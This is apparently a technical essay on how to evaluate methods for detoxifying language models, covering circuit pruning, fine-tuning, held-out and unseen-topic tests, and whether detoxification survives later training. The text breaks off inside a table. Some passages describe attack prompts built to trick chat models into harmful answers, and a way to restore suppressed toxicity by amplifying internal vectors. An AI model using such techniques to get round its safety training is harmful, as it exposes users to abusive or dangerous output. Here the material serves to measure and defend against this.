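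Li and colleagues looked for a few connections inside GPT-2 Small that the model needs for toxic text but not for ordinary text. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 layers called MLPs, which process each token separately. Counting the model's input and output, that makes 158 components. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so one can remove a single component's output from another's input and leave it in place for all the others. Li and colleagues counted 11,611 such connections.

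To choose the cuts, they gave every connection a weight between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), started all of them at 1, and adjusted them to minimise

$$\text{loss}_{\text{ordinary}}-\alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{toxic}}+\lambda R$$

with $\alpha=0.2$. The first two terms reward the model for predicting ordinary text well and toxic text badly. $R$ is a penalty for cutting connections, and its strength $\lambda$ grew during training, so the search first found cuts that worked and then gave up the less useful ones. Finally, they rounded each weight to 0 or 1. In one version, which replaced the removed contributions with zero, this left 12 cuts. Another version replaced them with their average value and left 84. Li and colleagues argue that such a restricted method is less likely than ordinary training to memorise a small set of toxic examples, because it can only switch off connections that the model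 already has.

Li and colleagues compared the cuts with two other methods. Joint fine-tuning minimises the same first two terms but can change all the model's weights. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The table shows the average toxicity of continuations of toxic prompts and the loss on three kinds of text kept out of training.

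| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, selected prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text placed after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
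| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts reduced average toxicity by 28%, from 0.453 to 0.328, with almost no change in the loss on ordinary text. The starting value appears as 0.458 in the paper's text. The 84 cuts reduced toxicity by 38%.

Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity and even slightly improved the loss on ordinary text. But when ordinary text followed toxic text, the loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402 (last column), raising perplexity from about 100 to about 1,600. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to become incoherent after toxic text. The toxicity test used toxic prompts, so its score of 0.009 was measured when the model was least coherent, and gibberish usually gets a low toxicity score. If Li and colleagues had measured the loss only on ordinary text by itself, joint fine-tuning would have looked like the best method by far.

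Li and colleagues aimed to remove toxic behaviour, which they define as giving the model a high loss on examples of it, but the 12 cuts raised the loss on toxic text by only 0.07. With 84 cuts the loss fell, so the model predicted other people's toxic text slightly better than the original did, even though it wrote less toxic text itself. A test should include both loss and generated text, because the two can give different results.

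The experiment used different scorers for selection and grading, with the classifier Detoxify as the grader. But the two scorers are similar. Their scores on the tweets in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool.

### What the cuts may have removed

Li and colleagues conclude that they reduced toxic generation with little damage to the model's performance on other inputs. The reduction is well supported for prompts from the same board, but support for the claim about other inputs depends on which ones they tested.

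The 4chan posts differ from OpenWebText in at least four ways. They are more toxic. They are mostly about politics, race and nationality, whereas the web pages cover many subjects. They are informal and full of the board's slang, whereas many of the web pages are edited articles. They all come from one site, with its own running jokes and formatting. Any of these differences could help the search separate the two collections. If the cuts weakened the model's ability to write in the style of 4chan, its continuations would sound more like web articles and would probably contain fewer insults, which would lower the toxicity score even if the model had learned nothing about toxicity in general.

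Civil political text would help to distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues did not test any. OpenWebText does contain some political articles, and the 12 cuts raised its average loss by only 0.016. If a tenth of the collection is political and the loss on everything else stayed the same, the loss on political articles would have risen by 0.16. That would increase their perplexity by 17%, which is noticeable but not disastrous. The loss on the 4chan posts rose even less, although they are full of political talk. The 12 cuts therefore seem unlikely to have severely damaged the model's predictions of political text, at least as measured by loss.

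Joint fine-tuning is more worrying because it raised the loss on the 4chan posts by almost 7. The loss on political articles in OpenWebText can't have risen nearly as much on average, or the overall loss would have risen too. But a civil argument about immigration in the informal style of a forum is much closer to the toxic examples than a newspaper article is, so the model might handle it very badly.

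### The fall from 0.944

The most impressive figure for the 12 cuts is the fall from 0.944 to 0.567 on the "selected" prompts. A prompt was selected if the original model's continuation scored above 0.9, so that model's average had to be above 0.9. The selection did not depend on the treated model's scores, so the comparison favors the treated model.

Some of these prompts, like some in the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, are on the list partly by chance. A second run of the original model would therefore score lower even without any treatment (regression to the mean).

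The results for all the prompts allow a rough estimate of this effect. Across all toxic prompts, the 12 cuts lowered average toxicity by 0.125. If they lowered it by the same amount on the selected prompts, a second run of the original model on those prompts would have averaged about $0.567+0.125\approx 0.69$. If they lowered it by the same percentage, a second run would have averaged about $0.567/0.724\approx 0.78$. Selection would then account for 0.16 to 0.25 of the total fall of 0.377, or 43% to 67%. If the cuts work especially well on the worst prompts, selection accounts for less.

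These are estimates from averages, and running the original model a second time would be better. If the model always picks the most likely token, a second run will repeat the first, so the researcher would have to reword the prompts slightly instead. The fall from 0.453 to 0.328 does not have this selection problem, because Li and colleagues did not choose the full set of prompts by the original model's output. It summarizes the effect of the cuts better, although they don't give the number of prompts or a confidence interval.

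### A test with four kinds of text

To find out whether a method has learned tone or topic, a researcher needs four kinds of text: political and toxic, political and civil, non-political and toxic, and non-political and civil. Li and colleagues tested text close to the first and last kinds. In the invented example below, two methods have identical results on those two kinds.

| Text | Loss before | Loss after method A | Loss after method B |
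|---|---|---|---|
| Political, toxic | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Political, civil | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Non-political, toxic | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Non-political, civil | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Let $\Delta$ be the loss gap, meaning the loss after detoxification minus the loss before. Both methods have a loss gap of 1.0 on toxic political text and 0.1 on civil non-political text, so a test limited to those cells would rate them equally. The cost to the topic is a difference between two loss gaps, which is why statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences:

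$$\text{topic cost}=\Delta_{\text{political, civil}}-\Delta_{\text{non-political, civil}}$$

This difference is $0.1-0.1=0$ for method A and $0.8-0.1=0.7$ for method B. Method B has therefore doubled the perplexity of civil political text relative to that of other civil text, which means it has mostly trained the model to avoid politics.

The effect on tone, within politics, is

$$\text{tone effect}=\Delta_{\text{political, toxic}}-\Delta_{\text{political, civil}}$$

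This difference is $1.0-0.1=0.9$ for method A and $1.0-0.8=0.2$ for method B. The same calculation for non-political text gives 0.8 and 0.2. Method A therefore makes abuse less likely on other subjects too, while method B does little against abuse on any subject once we subtract the damage to civil text.

Subtracting the loss before treatment is necessary because some texts are harder to predict than others. After method B, civil political text has a loss 0.6 higher than other civil text, but it started 0.1 lower, so comparing only the final losses would understate the damage.

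The calculation assumes that, if a method had no effect on the topic, both kinds of civil text would have the same loss gap. This assumption would fail if the civil political text came from 4chan and the other civil text came from newspapers, since a method that disrupted informal writing would then appear to make the model worse on politics. All four kinds of text should therefore come from the same site and have similar lengths and dates. For the 4chan experiment, low-scoring posts from the Politically Incorrect board could supply the civil political text, and another board could supply the rest. Reddit may be easier, because Rajadesingan and colleagues found a lot of political talk in its non-political communities. In either case, people should check the labels, because a political post with a low Perspective score can still be politely contemptuous.

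The researcher can check for one-sidedness by splitting the civil political text by stance. If the loss gap is 0.1 for civil arguments in favour of immigration and 0.5 for civil arguments against it, the method has made one side of the debate harder for the model to write. The researcher should also sample continuations of prompts from every cell and check whether civil political prompts still lead to political text, since the experiment with 84 cuts showed that what a model writes can change without the change showing up in the loss.

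### Fine-tuning on political argument

Training a model on political argument can make it more toxic, even when the source is known for civility. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on posts from Change My View (a strictly moderated Reddit debate forum), on Twitter replies to members of Congress, and on both together. They chose this older model partly because newer ones often refuse to write adversarial text. They asked each version for political arguments built around given keywords and scored the results with Perspective. For comparison, they also scored the original human posts and the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning, given a few example posts in the prompt.

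| Source | Human posts | Fine-tuned model | Model with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.180 | 0.210 | 0.064 |
| Reddit and Twitter | 0.187 | 0.176 | 0.073 |
| Twitter | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.082 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which states that fine-tuning on Reddit gave safer arguments and fine-tuning on both sources amplified toxicity. The Reddit version had the highest average toxicity of the three, and the mixed version had the lowest. Churina and Jaidka acknowledge in their results that fine-tuning on Reddit unexpectedly increased toxicity. They report an effect size of 0.8 for the increase over the human posts, but the averages and standard deviations in their table give about 0.2, which is small.

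The difference between fine-tuning and prompting is much larger. All three fine-tuned versions were about as toxic as the people they learned from, while the prompted model was less than half as toxic. The Reddit posts were also less civil than the forum's reputation suggests. Among posts that gave reasons for a view, 22% were uncivil on Reddit and 21% on Twitter. Twitter was clearly worse only among posts that engaged with other people, where 44% were uncivil, compared with 29% on Reddit.

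Churina and Jaidka also rated how strongly each text disagreed with another viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 12, using a language model whose ratings closely matched those of human annotators. The fine-tuned versions averaged between 7.7 and 8.2, about the same as the human posts. The prompted model averaged 1.0 with Twitter examples and between 0.9 and 1.8 with no examples. So the prompted arguments were less toxic, but they also expressed almost no disagreement. The disagreement scale partly measures toxicity, because its highest ratings include insults, but that can't account for a fall from about 8 to about 1.

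This is an example of tone being confused with stance. A useful debating assistant would disagree strongly while keeping toxicity low, but none of the settings where both were measured achieved this. Asking the model to be polite did not solve the problem either. One response proposed a friendly conversation about accountable government, then ended with a hashtag calling a politician a crook.

The experiment does not test a detoxification method. It also does not include a model fine-tuned on non-political arguments, such as ones about football, so we can't tell whether those would have had the same effect. Perspective performed poorly on congressional tweets, so its scores may also miss politer forms of hostility in both the human and generated arguments.

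### The political leaning of detoxifying text

A detoxification method may also unintentionally change a model's political bias. UniDetox fine-tunes models on text that is more probable under GPT-2 XL than under a copy of it trained on hate speech. Lu and colleagues used PoliticalBiasBERT, which classifies text as left, right or centre, to compare this detoxifying text with ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL.

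| Text | Left | Right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 XL samples | 50.8% | 23.3% | 25.9% |
| Detoxifying text | 44.6% | 30.2% | 25.3% |

The detoxifying text had less left-leaning and more right-leaning content. Lu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in politically biased content and suggest that UniDetox can help to neutralise political bias in language models. The description is inaccurate, because the combined share of left-leaning and right-leaning content rose slightly, from 74.1% to 74.8%. According to the classifier, the text became more evenly split between left and right but no less partisan.

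The classifier's results may not be very informative, because it was designed for news articles and has to choose one of three political labels even for a recipe or a football report. Many datasets for this task also label each article with its outlet's leaning, so a classifier trained on them can learn to recognise a newspaper's style or usual subjects instead of an opinion. Only two of the political-leaning datasets examined in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) had labels for individual articles. The news collection behind PoliticalBiasBERT does have article labels, but GPT-2's free-running text is still very different from news. It would have been better to set aside the non-political samples first, and then have people check the labels on a portion of the rest.

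Chance is a less likely explanation for the shift. Lu and colleagues generated 640 texts of each kind and repeated this five times. The rise in right-leaning content is nearly three times its standard error if the percentages come from a single batch, and an even larger multiple if they come from all five.

The cause of the shift is unknown. The hate speech used to train the toxic copy may contain political vocabulary that the method then avoids, or the classifier may respond to a change of subject. The shift was also found in the text used for fine-tuning, not in what the detoxified models wrote afterwards, so those models might have moved to the right or not at all. Testing this would require giving the original and detoxified models the same civil political prompts and having people judge the stance of the continuations without knowing which model wrote them.

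## Held-out prompts

People will give a detoxified model prompts that nobody used while building it, so it should be tested on new prompts too. How new they are can make a large difference to the results. Suppose an engineer builds a method using a sentence from a match report, "The crowd booed because the referee was such a", as a prompt. A test prompt might be another sentence from that report, a paraphrase ("Fans jeered at the referee, who is a complete"), the opening of a short story, or a sentence from a newspaper printed after the engineer finished. All of these count as held out, but a method could do well on the match report and badly on the newspaper.

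| Test prompts | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the same dataset | The method works only on the exact prompts used to build it | It relies on near-copies of those prompts |
| Other websites, threads or authors in the same dataset | It relies on near-copies, or on one site's or writer's habits | It relies on how the dataset's makers chose and cut the text |
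| Reworded versions of the building prompts | It relies on particular phrases | It fails on other subjects |
| Another dataset | It relies on the habits of one dataset | Researchers tuned it on the new set, or the model has memorised the text |
| Prompts written after the method was final | Tuning on the test prompts, and memorised text | The scorer is wrong |

A model can pass a test on reworded prompts and still fail one on another dataset, because the reworded prompts can come from the same source as the originals. The reverse can also happen, because another dataset can contain the same stock phrases.

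The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the first halves of sentences from public web pages, and the training data of newer models probably includes many of the full sentences. A model may then complete a prompt from memory, which tells us little about how it continues unfamiliar text. To avoid this, researchers can publish the detoxification method and its settings, collect sentences that appeared afterwards, and test the model on them once. If they use the results to improve the method, the prompts become tuning data. None of the experiments below used prompts collected this way.

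### Why a random split is too easy

Web text is full of near-copies, such as agency reports that several newspapers print with small changes. If a random share $f$ of a dataset goes into building the method, and a test prompt has $m$ near-copies in the dataset, the chance that at least one of them was used for building is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If a random split puts a fraction $f=0.85$ of the prompts in the building set, a test prompt with one near-copy has an 85% chance of that copy being in the building set. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one is there is 98%. Suppose 40% of the test prompts have a near-copy in the building set, and the method reduces toxicity by 60% on those and by 20% on the rest. If both groups start out equally toxic, the researcher will report a 36% reduction, but users with new prompts will get 20%. Researchers can prevent this by searching for near-copies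 before splitting and keeping each group of them on one side of the split.

Shared templates have a similar effect even when no two prompts are near-copies. GPT-3 generated the statements in ToxiGen by imitating sets of example sentences, so a random split can put statements that imitate the same examples on both sides. Splitting by example set is safer.

A third leak comes from tuning. Saglam and Kalogerias chose the settings for their method, TIDE, by comparing 126 combinations on roughly 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that made GPT-2 especially toxic. They then tested it on the 1,199 hardest prompts in the same dataset, which probably include most of the 100. Picking the best of many combinations favours lucky ones. If all 126 worked equally well and their scores varied independently, the best would still look about 2.6 standard errors better than the average. With 100 prompts and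 a standard deviation of 0.22 between prompts, that is an advantage of about 0.06. The true figure would be smaller, because all the combinations were tested on the same prompts and so their scores rise and fall together.

Luck on this scale can't explain TIDE's main result on GPT-2 Large, where the average highest score fell from 0.591 to 0.156, but it could easily determine which of two good methods ranks first. Duan and colleagues compared settings for GLOSS by their toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, partly to guide their choice, and mention no separate tuning prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, GLOSS scored 0.228 on that dataset and ProFS, an earlier method of the same type, scored 0.231. That difference is far too small to show that GLOSS is better.

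New prompts do not help at all when training and grading use the same scorer, because its mistakes stay the same.

### Quark on web sentences and stories

Quark, a reinforcement learning method from 2022, is an early example of a method tested on prompts from two sources. In each round of training, the model writes continuations of the training prompts, Perspective scores them, and a program sorts them into five equal groups by score. The program then puts a special token for the group in front of each text, and the model trains on the labelled texts, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At test time, the program always supplies the token for the least toxic group.

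Lu and colleagues trained Quark on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on 10,000 held-out, non-toxic prompts from the same dataset. They also tested it on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for writing stories. The table gives expected maximum toxicity, followed by toxicity probability.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.527; 52.0% | 0.572; 61.0% |
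| DExperts | 0.314; 12.8% | 0.343; 15.6% |
| GeDi | 0.363; 21.7% | 0.261; 5.0% |
| Quark | 0.196; 3.5% | 0.193; 1.8% |

Quark reduced expected maximum toxicity by 63% on the web sentences and by 66% on the stories, so the gain did not depend on prompts from the training source. Its lead over DExperts was also larger on the stories. DExperts left 3.7 times as many prompts with a toxic continuation as Quark did on web sentences, and 8.7 times as many on stories. Because DExperts learned from online comments, Quark's lead should have been smaller on stories if Quark had mainly learned patterns specific to RealToxicityPrompts.

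The web figures mix scores from different years because Lu and colleagues copied the other three models' rows from Liu and colleagues' 2021 tests. Those tests did not use stories, so the story figures should not have this problem.

A good score on a new source can also come from bad text. GeDi, another steering method, scores much better on stories than on web sentences, but its stories had a perplexity of 91, compared with 13 for the untreated model and 14 for Quark.

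Perspective provided both Quark's training reward and its toxicity scores, so the human ratings are more convincing evidence. People compared one continuation from Quark with one from GPT-2 and could call them equal. On web sentences, they chose Quark's as less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's in 7%. On stories, the figures were 18% and 6%. Quark's advantage in these ratings was modest, but nearly all of it carried over to stories, the new source of prompts.

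### Two methods from 2026 on several prompt sets

Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on the 1,199 hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on about 1,500 English prompts they chose from PolygloToxicityPrompts as likely to provoke toxic text. They used Detoxify to score the first ten tokens of each continuation.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | Reduction | PolygloToxicityPrompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
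| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 → 0.283 | 38% | 0.481 → 0.298 | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.471 → 0.262 | 44% | 0.533 → 0.263 | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 → 0.253 | 44% | 0.614 → 0.134 | 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 → 0.214 | 54% | 0.552 → 0.242 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 → 0.245 | 43% | 0.643 → 0.161 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 → 0.228 | 46% | 0.459 → 0.215 | 53% |

On every model, GLOSS reduces toxicity at least as much on the other dataset as it does on RealToxicityPrompts. This is good evidence that the effect is not an artefact of tuning, because settings fitted too closely to RealToxicityPrompts should produce smaller reductions on the other dataset. It is weaker evidence that GLOSS works on all kinds of prompt, because the two datasets are similar. Both consist of web text cut in half and selected with Perspective, and they differ mainly in prompt length.

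The ranking of methods changed even between such similar datasets. On Qwen3 8B, preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 13% on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 30% for ProFS. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, preference optimisation reduced it by 39% and ProFS by 37%. Results from RealToxicityPrompts alone would have suggested that preference optimisation barely worked on this model.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on three prompt sets with less in common: the hard part of RealToxicityPrompts; AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions designed to draw harmful answers; and BOLD's openings from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic, for three of their four models.

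| Model | RealToxicityPrompts (hard) | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 7.2% → 0.0% | 1.4% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 10.1% → 0.1% | 0.3% → 0.0% |

The settings stayed the same across prompt sets, so AttaQ and BOLD are a fair check on the tuning, though BOLD adds little because the untreated models hardly ever wrote anything toxic there. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE reduced the average highest score by 74% on RealToxicityPrompts, 40% on AttaQ and 36% on BOLD. The smaller reductions on AttaQ and BOLD do not show that TIDE generalises badly. They are to be expected, because TIDE stops adjusting a prompt once the continuation scores below 0.5, and most continuations on those two sets started below that.

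TIDE uses the grader to adjust every test prompt, so in one respect no prompt is held out from it. A researcher can still score the continuations with a classifier that TIDE didn't use. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's average highest score under Perspective was 0.156, compared with 0.209 for RAD, a steering method, at about the same perplexity. When Detoxify scored the same continuations, the figures were 0.114 and 0.121, so TIDE's lead fell from 0.053 to 0.007. On Qwen3 4B, the lead was 0.131 under Perspective and 0.146 under Detoxify. TIDE's advantage over RAD is therefore well supported on Qwen3 but doubtful on GPT-2.

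It also helps to test a method on held-out prompts from the dataset it used. Tian and colleagues report no result on held-out WildJailbreak examples, so we can't tell whether their method gains little on RealToxicityPrompts because it fails to carry over to prompts from other sources or because it is weak everywhere.

### New questions and new phrasings

A benchmark called SafeEdit separates two ways in which a prompt can be new. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built it for chat models and use "toxic" to mean unsafe in general, including advice on selling stolen art. Each query combines one of 540 harmful questions with one of 48 attack prompts, which are texts meant to trick a model into answering. An editing method adjusts the model using a single query, made of question $q$ and attack prompt $a$. The researchers then vary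 the two parts separately:

- $[q,a]$: the query used for the edit
- $[q]$: the same question without an attack prompt
- $[q,a']$: the same question with a different attack prompt
- $[q',a]$: a different question with the same attack prompt
- $[q',a']$: a different question with a different attack prompt

Each measure is the percentage of answers that a classifier labels safe, averaged over many edits. The results for Llama 2 7B Chat show why the distinction is useful. FT-L fine-tunes one layer of the model, and DINM is Wang and colleagues' own method.

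| Query | Untreated | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[q,a]$ | 44.4 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| $[q]$ | 84.3 | 89.7 | 95.6 |
| $[q,a']$ | 22.0 | 47.5 | 77.3 |
| $[q',a]$ | 46.6 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| $[q',a']$ | 21.2 | 38.8 | 77.5 |

After an FT-L edit, the model was almost as safe on a new question as on the original, provided the attack prompt stayed the same. With a new attack prompt, more than half of its answers were unsafe, even to the original question. FT-L had apparently trained the model to react to the attack prompt rather than to the harmful request. FT-L and DINM look equally good on the edited query and on new questions with the same attack prompt, and the difference between them appears only when the attack prompt changes.

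A random split of all 25,920 combinations would miss this, because almost every test query would pair a familiar question with a familiar attack prompt. Averaging the measures also hides it. Wang and colleagues report an average generalisation score of 74.0 for FT-L, but its four generalisation scores average 68.1, so the published figure evidently includes the score on the edited query itself.

*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), which presents another editing method, reuses these measures. The same design would work for tests of toxic continuations, with the prompt's subject replacing the question and its phrasing replacing the attack prompt. If a method was built on "Everyone on the council is a bunch of", a researcher could test the same phrasing about a football club, a different phrasing about the council, and a different phrasing about the club. The researcher also has to run the untreated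 model on all the same prompts, because some combinations of subject and phrasing produce safer output even without treatment. In the SafeEdit results, for example, 84% of the untreated model's answers were safe when there was no attack prompt.

### Whether the gain survives later training

A model can pass every test described so far and become toxic again when somebody modifies it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined one reason for this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 Medium with preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Average toxicity on the hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, so the training also reduced toxicity on prompts that didn't come from Wikipedia.

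Lee and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key vector determines how strongly the pair responds to the text so far, and the value vector makes certain words more probable when the pair responds. One value vector promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and others promote swear words. Preference optimisation barely changed these vectors. Tiny changes spread over earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that the pairs that promote toxic words responded less. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors without removing them.

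To confirm the explanation, they multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten so that those pairs would respond strongly again. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before treatment, and perplexity on Wikipedia text did not get worse.

In 2026, Duan and colleagues followed this up with the opposite experiment, switching off the 500 most toxic vectors. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 Medium and by 0.04 on a small Qwen3 model. They argue that the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same words. So the seven vectors are enough to bring toxicity back when their keys are multiplied by ten, but they are not its only source. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that preference optimisation leaves the model able to write abuse, but not that ordinary use or training would bring the abuse back, because they amplified the keys deliberately.

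Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) studied the effect of ordinary training in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They fine-tuned six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a set of 15,000 everyday instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. The 2,400 test prompts came mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, and half of those were severely toxic. The table gives the share of toxic continuations. Microsoft did not release the base versions of its Phi models.

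| Model | Base model | Developer's chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

If $B$ is the base model's rate, $T$ the chat model's and $T'$ the rate after further fine-tuning, the share of the developer's reduction that was lost is

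$$\frac{T'-T}{B-T}$$

This is 86% for Llama 3.1 and 90% for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2B lost all of its reduction and became more toxic than its base model. Llama 2 lost none of its reduction, but its developer's training had achieved the smallest relative reduction of the four. The scorer was a hate speech classifier that detects abuse of groups, so the figures may not reflect ordinary insults.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training or may learn a new style from Dolly. Forgetting should move the models back towards the rates of their base models, while learning a new style should bring them all to similar rates. The figures fit the second explanation slightly better. The rates of the six chat models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Of the four models with a known base rate, the one with the most toxic base model ended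 up least toxic and the one with the least toxic base model ended up most toxic, but four models are too few to show which explanation is right.

Fine-tuning the base models on Dolly as well would have been a useful control. If base Llama 3.1 also reached 7.3% after Dolly, none of the developer's detoxification would be left. If it reached 12%, much of the detoxification would remain, even though the chat model's own rate had risen. Any detoxification method that changes a model's weights could be tested the same way, by fine-tuning the treated and untreated models on the same harmless data and comparing them on the same held-out prompts. Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS against automated attacks but not against further training, so we don't know whether removing toxic directions from the weights lasts longer than bypassing them.

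The problem also affects models that people download. Hawkins and colleagues tested twelve popular versions of the six chat models, each fine-tuned by other developers. Eight were more toxic than the original and four were less toxic, though many of the differences were small. The purpose of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict the change in toxicity. A version of Phi-3 mini went from 3.5% to 10.0%, while a version of Gemma 2 2B altered to refuse less went from 0.6% to only 0.8%. None of the twelve came with published safety results.

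Later training can't erase a method like TIDE, which works while the model generates text and doesn't change the model's weights. But it may need new settings after that training, since Saglam and Kalogerias had to choose different settings for each of their four models. It also protects only the people who run it, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

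## Unseen topics

A topic is unseen if none of the data used to build a detoxification method concern it. Held-out prompts may still cover topics in that data. For example, a method built using a thousand insults to immigrants could be tested on a thousand different insults to immigrants. A test on an unseen topic can show whether the method generalizes beyond abuse of the people and subjects in its data.

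### What can be new

Suppose the engineer collected the insults from English posts on one forum. The test text can differ from them in target, source, form or language.

| What is new | Test text |
|---|---|
| Target group | Posts from the same forum that openly insult people with disabilities |
| Source | Newspaper comments that openly insult immigrants |
| Form of toxicity | Posts from the same forum arguing politely that immigrants are dishonest by nature |
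| Language | German forum posts that openly insult immigrants |

Papers often call any of these "out-of-distribution", although a method can pass one test and fail another. A method that only avoids the insult words in its data would probably do well on the newspaper comments, and also on the posts about disability if people insult both groups with the same words. It would probably fail on the polite posts and the German ones.

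### Leaving one topic out

The standard way to test a new target group or subject is to withhold each topic in turn:

1. Sort the toxic texts by topic, for example race, religion, gender, disability and immigration.
2. Remove every text about one topic from both the training data and the tuning data. A keyword search helps here, because a text labelled as an attack on women may also mock disabled people.
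3. Build the method on the remaining texts, adding more of them so that the amount of data stays the same.
4. Sample continuations from the untreated and treated models, using prompts about the missing topic and about the others.
5. Put the topic back, remove the next one and repeat.

The transfer ratio compares the relative reductions in toxicity. If $B$ is the untreated model's score and $T$ the treated model's,

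$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{(B_{\text{unseen}}-T_{\text{unseen}})/B_{\text{unseen}}}{(B_{\text{seen}}-T_{\text{seen}})/B_{\text{seen}}}$$

Suppose toxicity probability falls from 0.40 to 0.10 on the seen topics, a 75% reduction, and from 0.30 to 0.15 on disability, the unseen topic, a 50% reduction. The ratio of the unseen reduction to the seen reduction is $0.50/0.75\approx 0.67$. A ratio of 1 means the method reduces toxicity by the same percentage on both, and a negative ratio usually means it made the model more toxic on the unseen topic.

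A low ratio may only mean that the missing topic is harder. To check this, the researcher can build another version with every topic included. If that version lowers the disability score from 0.30 to 0.12, a 60% reduction, then including disability in the data adds only 10 percentage points to the 50% reduction achieved without it. The ratio of the two reductions on the same prompts is $0.50/0.60\approx 0.83$.

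The ratio is also unstable when the method barely reduces toxicity. A reduction of 2% on seen topics and 4% on unseen ones gives a ratio of 2, which looks impressive even though both reductions are small. Researchers should therefore report the four scores alongside the ratio.

### UniDetox and disability

Lu and colleagues withheld one topic, disability, when they built UniDetox. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 hateful texts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, which gave them a toxic copy of the model. They then generated 640 texts of up to 256 tokens, favouring tokens that the original model found more probable than the toxic copy did:

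$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

To keep the texts readable, they excluded any token that was less than a tenth as probable as the original model's top choice. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and three larger models on the 640 texts.

The texts look harmless, and one is about a motorcycle tour. Lu and colleagues explain their effect by looking at the model's weights. If $\tau$ is the change in weights that turned the original model into the toxic copy, then for small changes

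$$s(x)\approx-\tau\cdot\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning on a text moves the weights in the direction $\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$, so a text with a high score moves the model away from the toxic copy.

The test prompts were ToxiGen statements about the four seen categories and physical and mental disability. The table lists toxicity probability, measured with Perspective API, first for the seen categories and then for disability. The two UniDetox rows differ in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

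| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT 6.7B | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.41; 0.26 | 0.68; 0.67 | 0.44; 0.35 | 0.42; 0.27 |
| Short safety instruction | 0.39; 0.25 | 0.52; 0.47 | 0.42; 0.32 | 0.42; 0.33 |
| Long safety instruction | 0.45; 0.31 | 0.60; 0.58 | 0.43; 0.33 | 0.41; 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 XL text | 0.36; 0.22 | 0.48; 0.41 | 0.33; 0.26 | 0.42; 0.30 |
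| LM-Steer | 0.32; 0.32 | 0.61; 0.58 | 0.19; 0.10 | 0.19; 0.13 |
| DExperts, toxic helper only | 0.37; 0.21 | 0.44; 0.41 | 0.11; 0.07 | 0.26; 0.14 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.37; 0.23 | 0.44; 0.40 | 0.37; 0.22 | 0.42; 0.27 |
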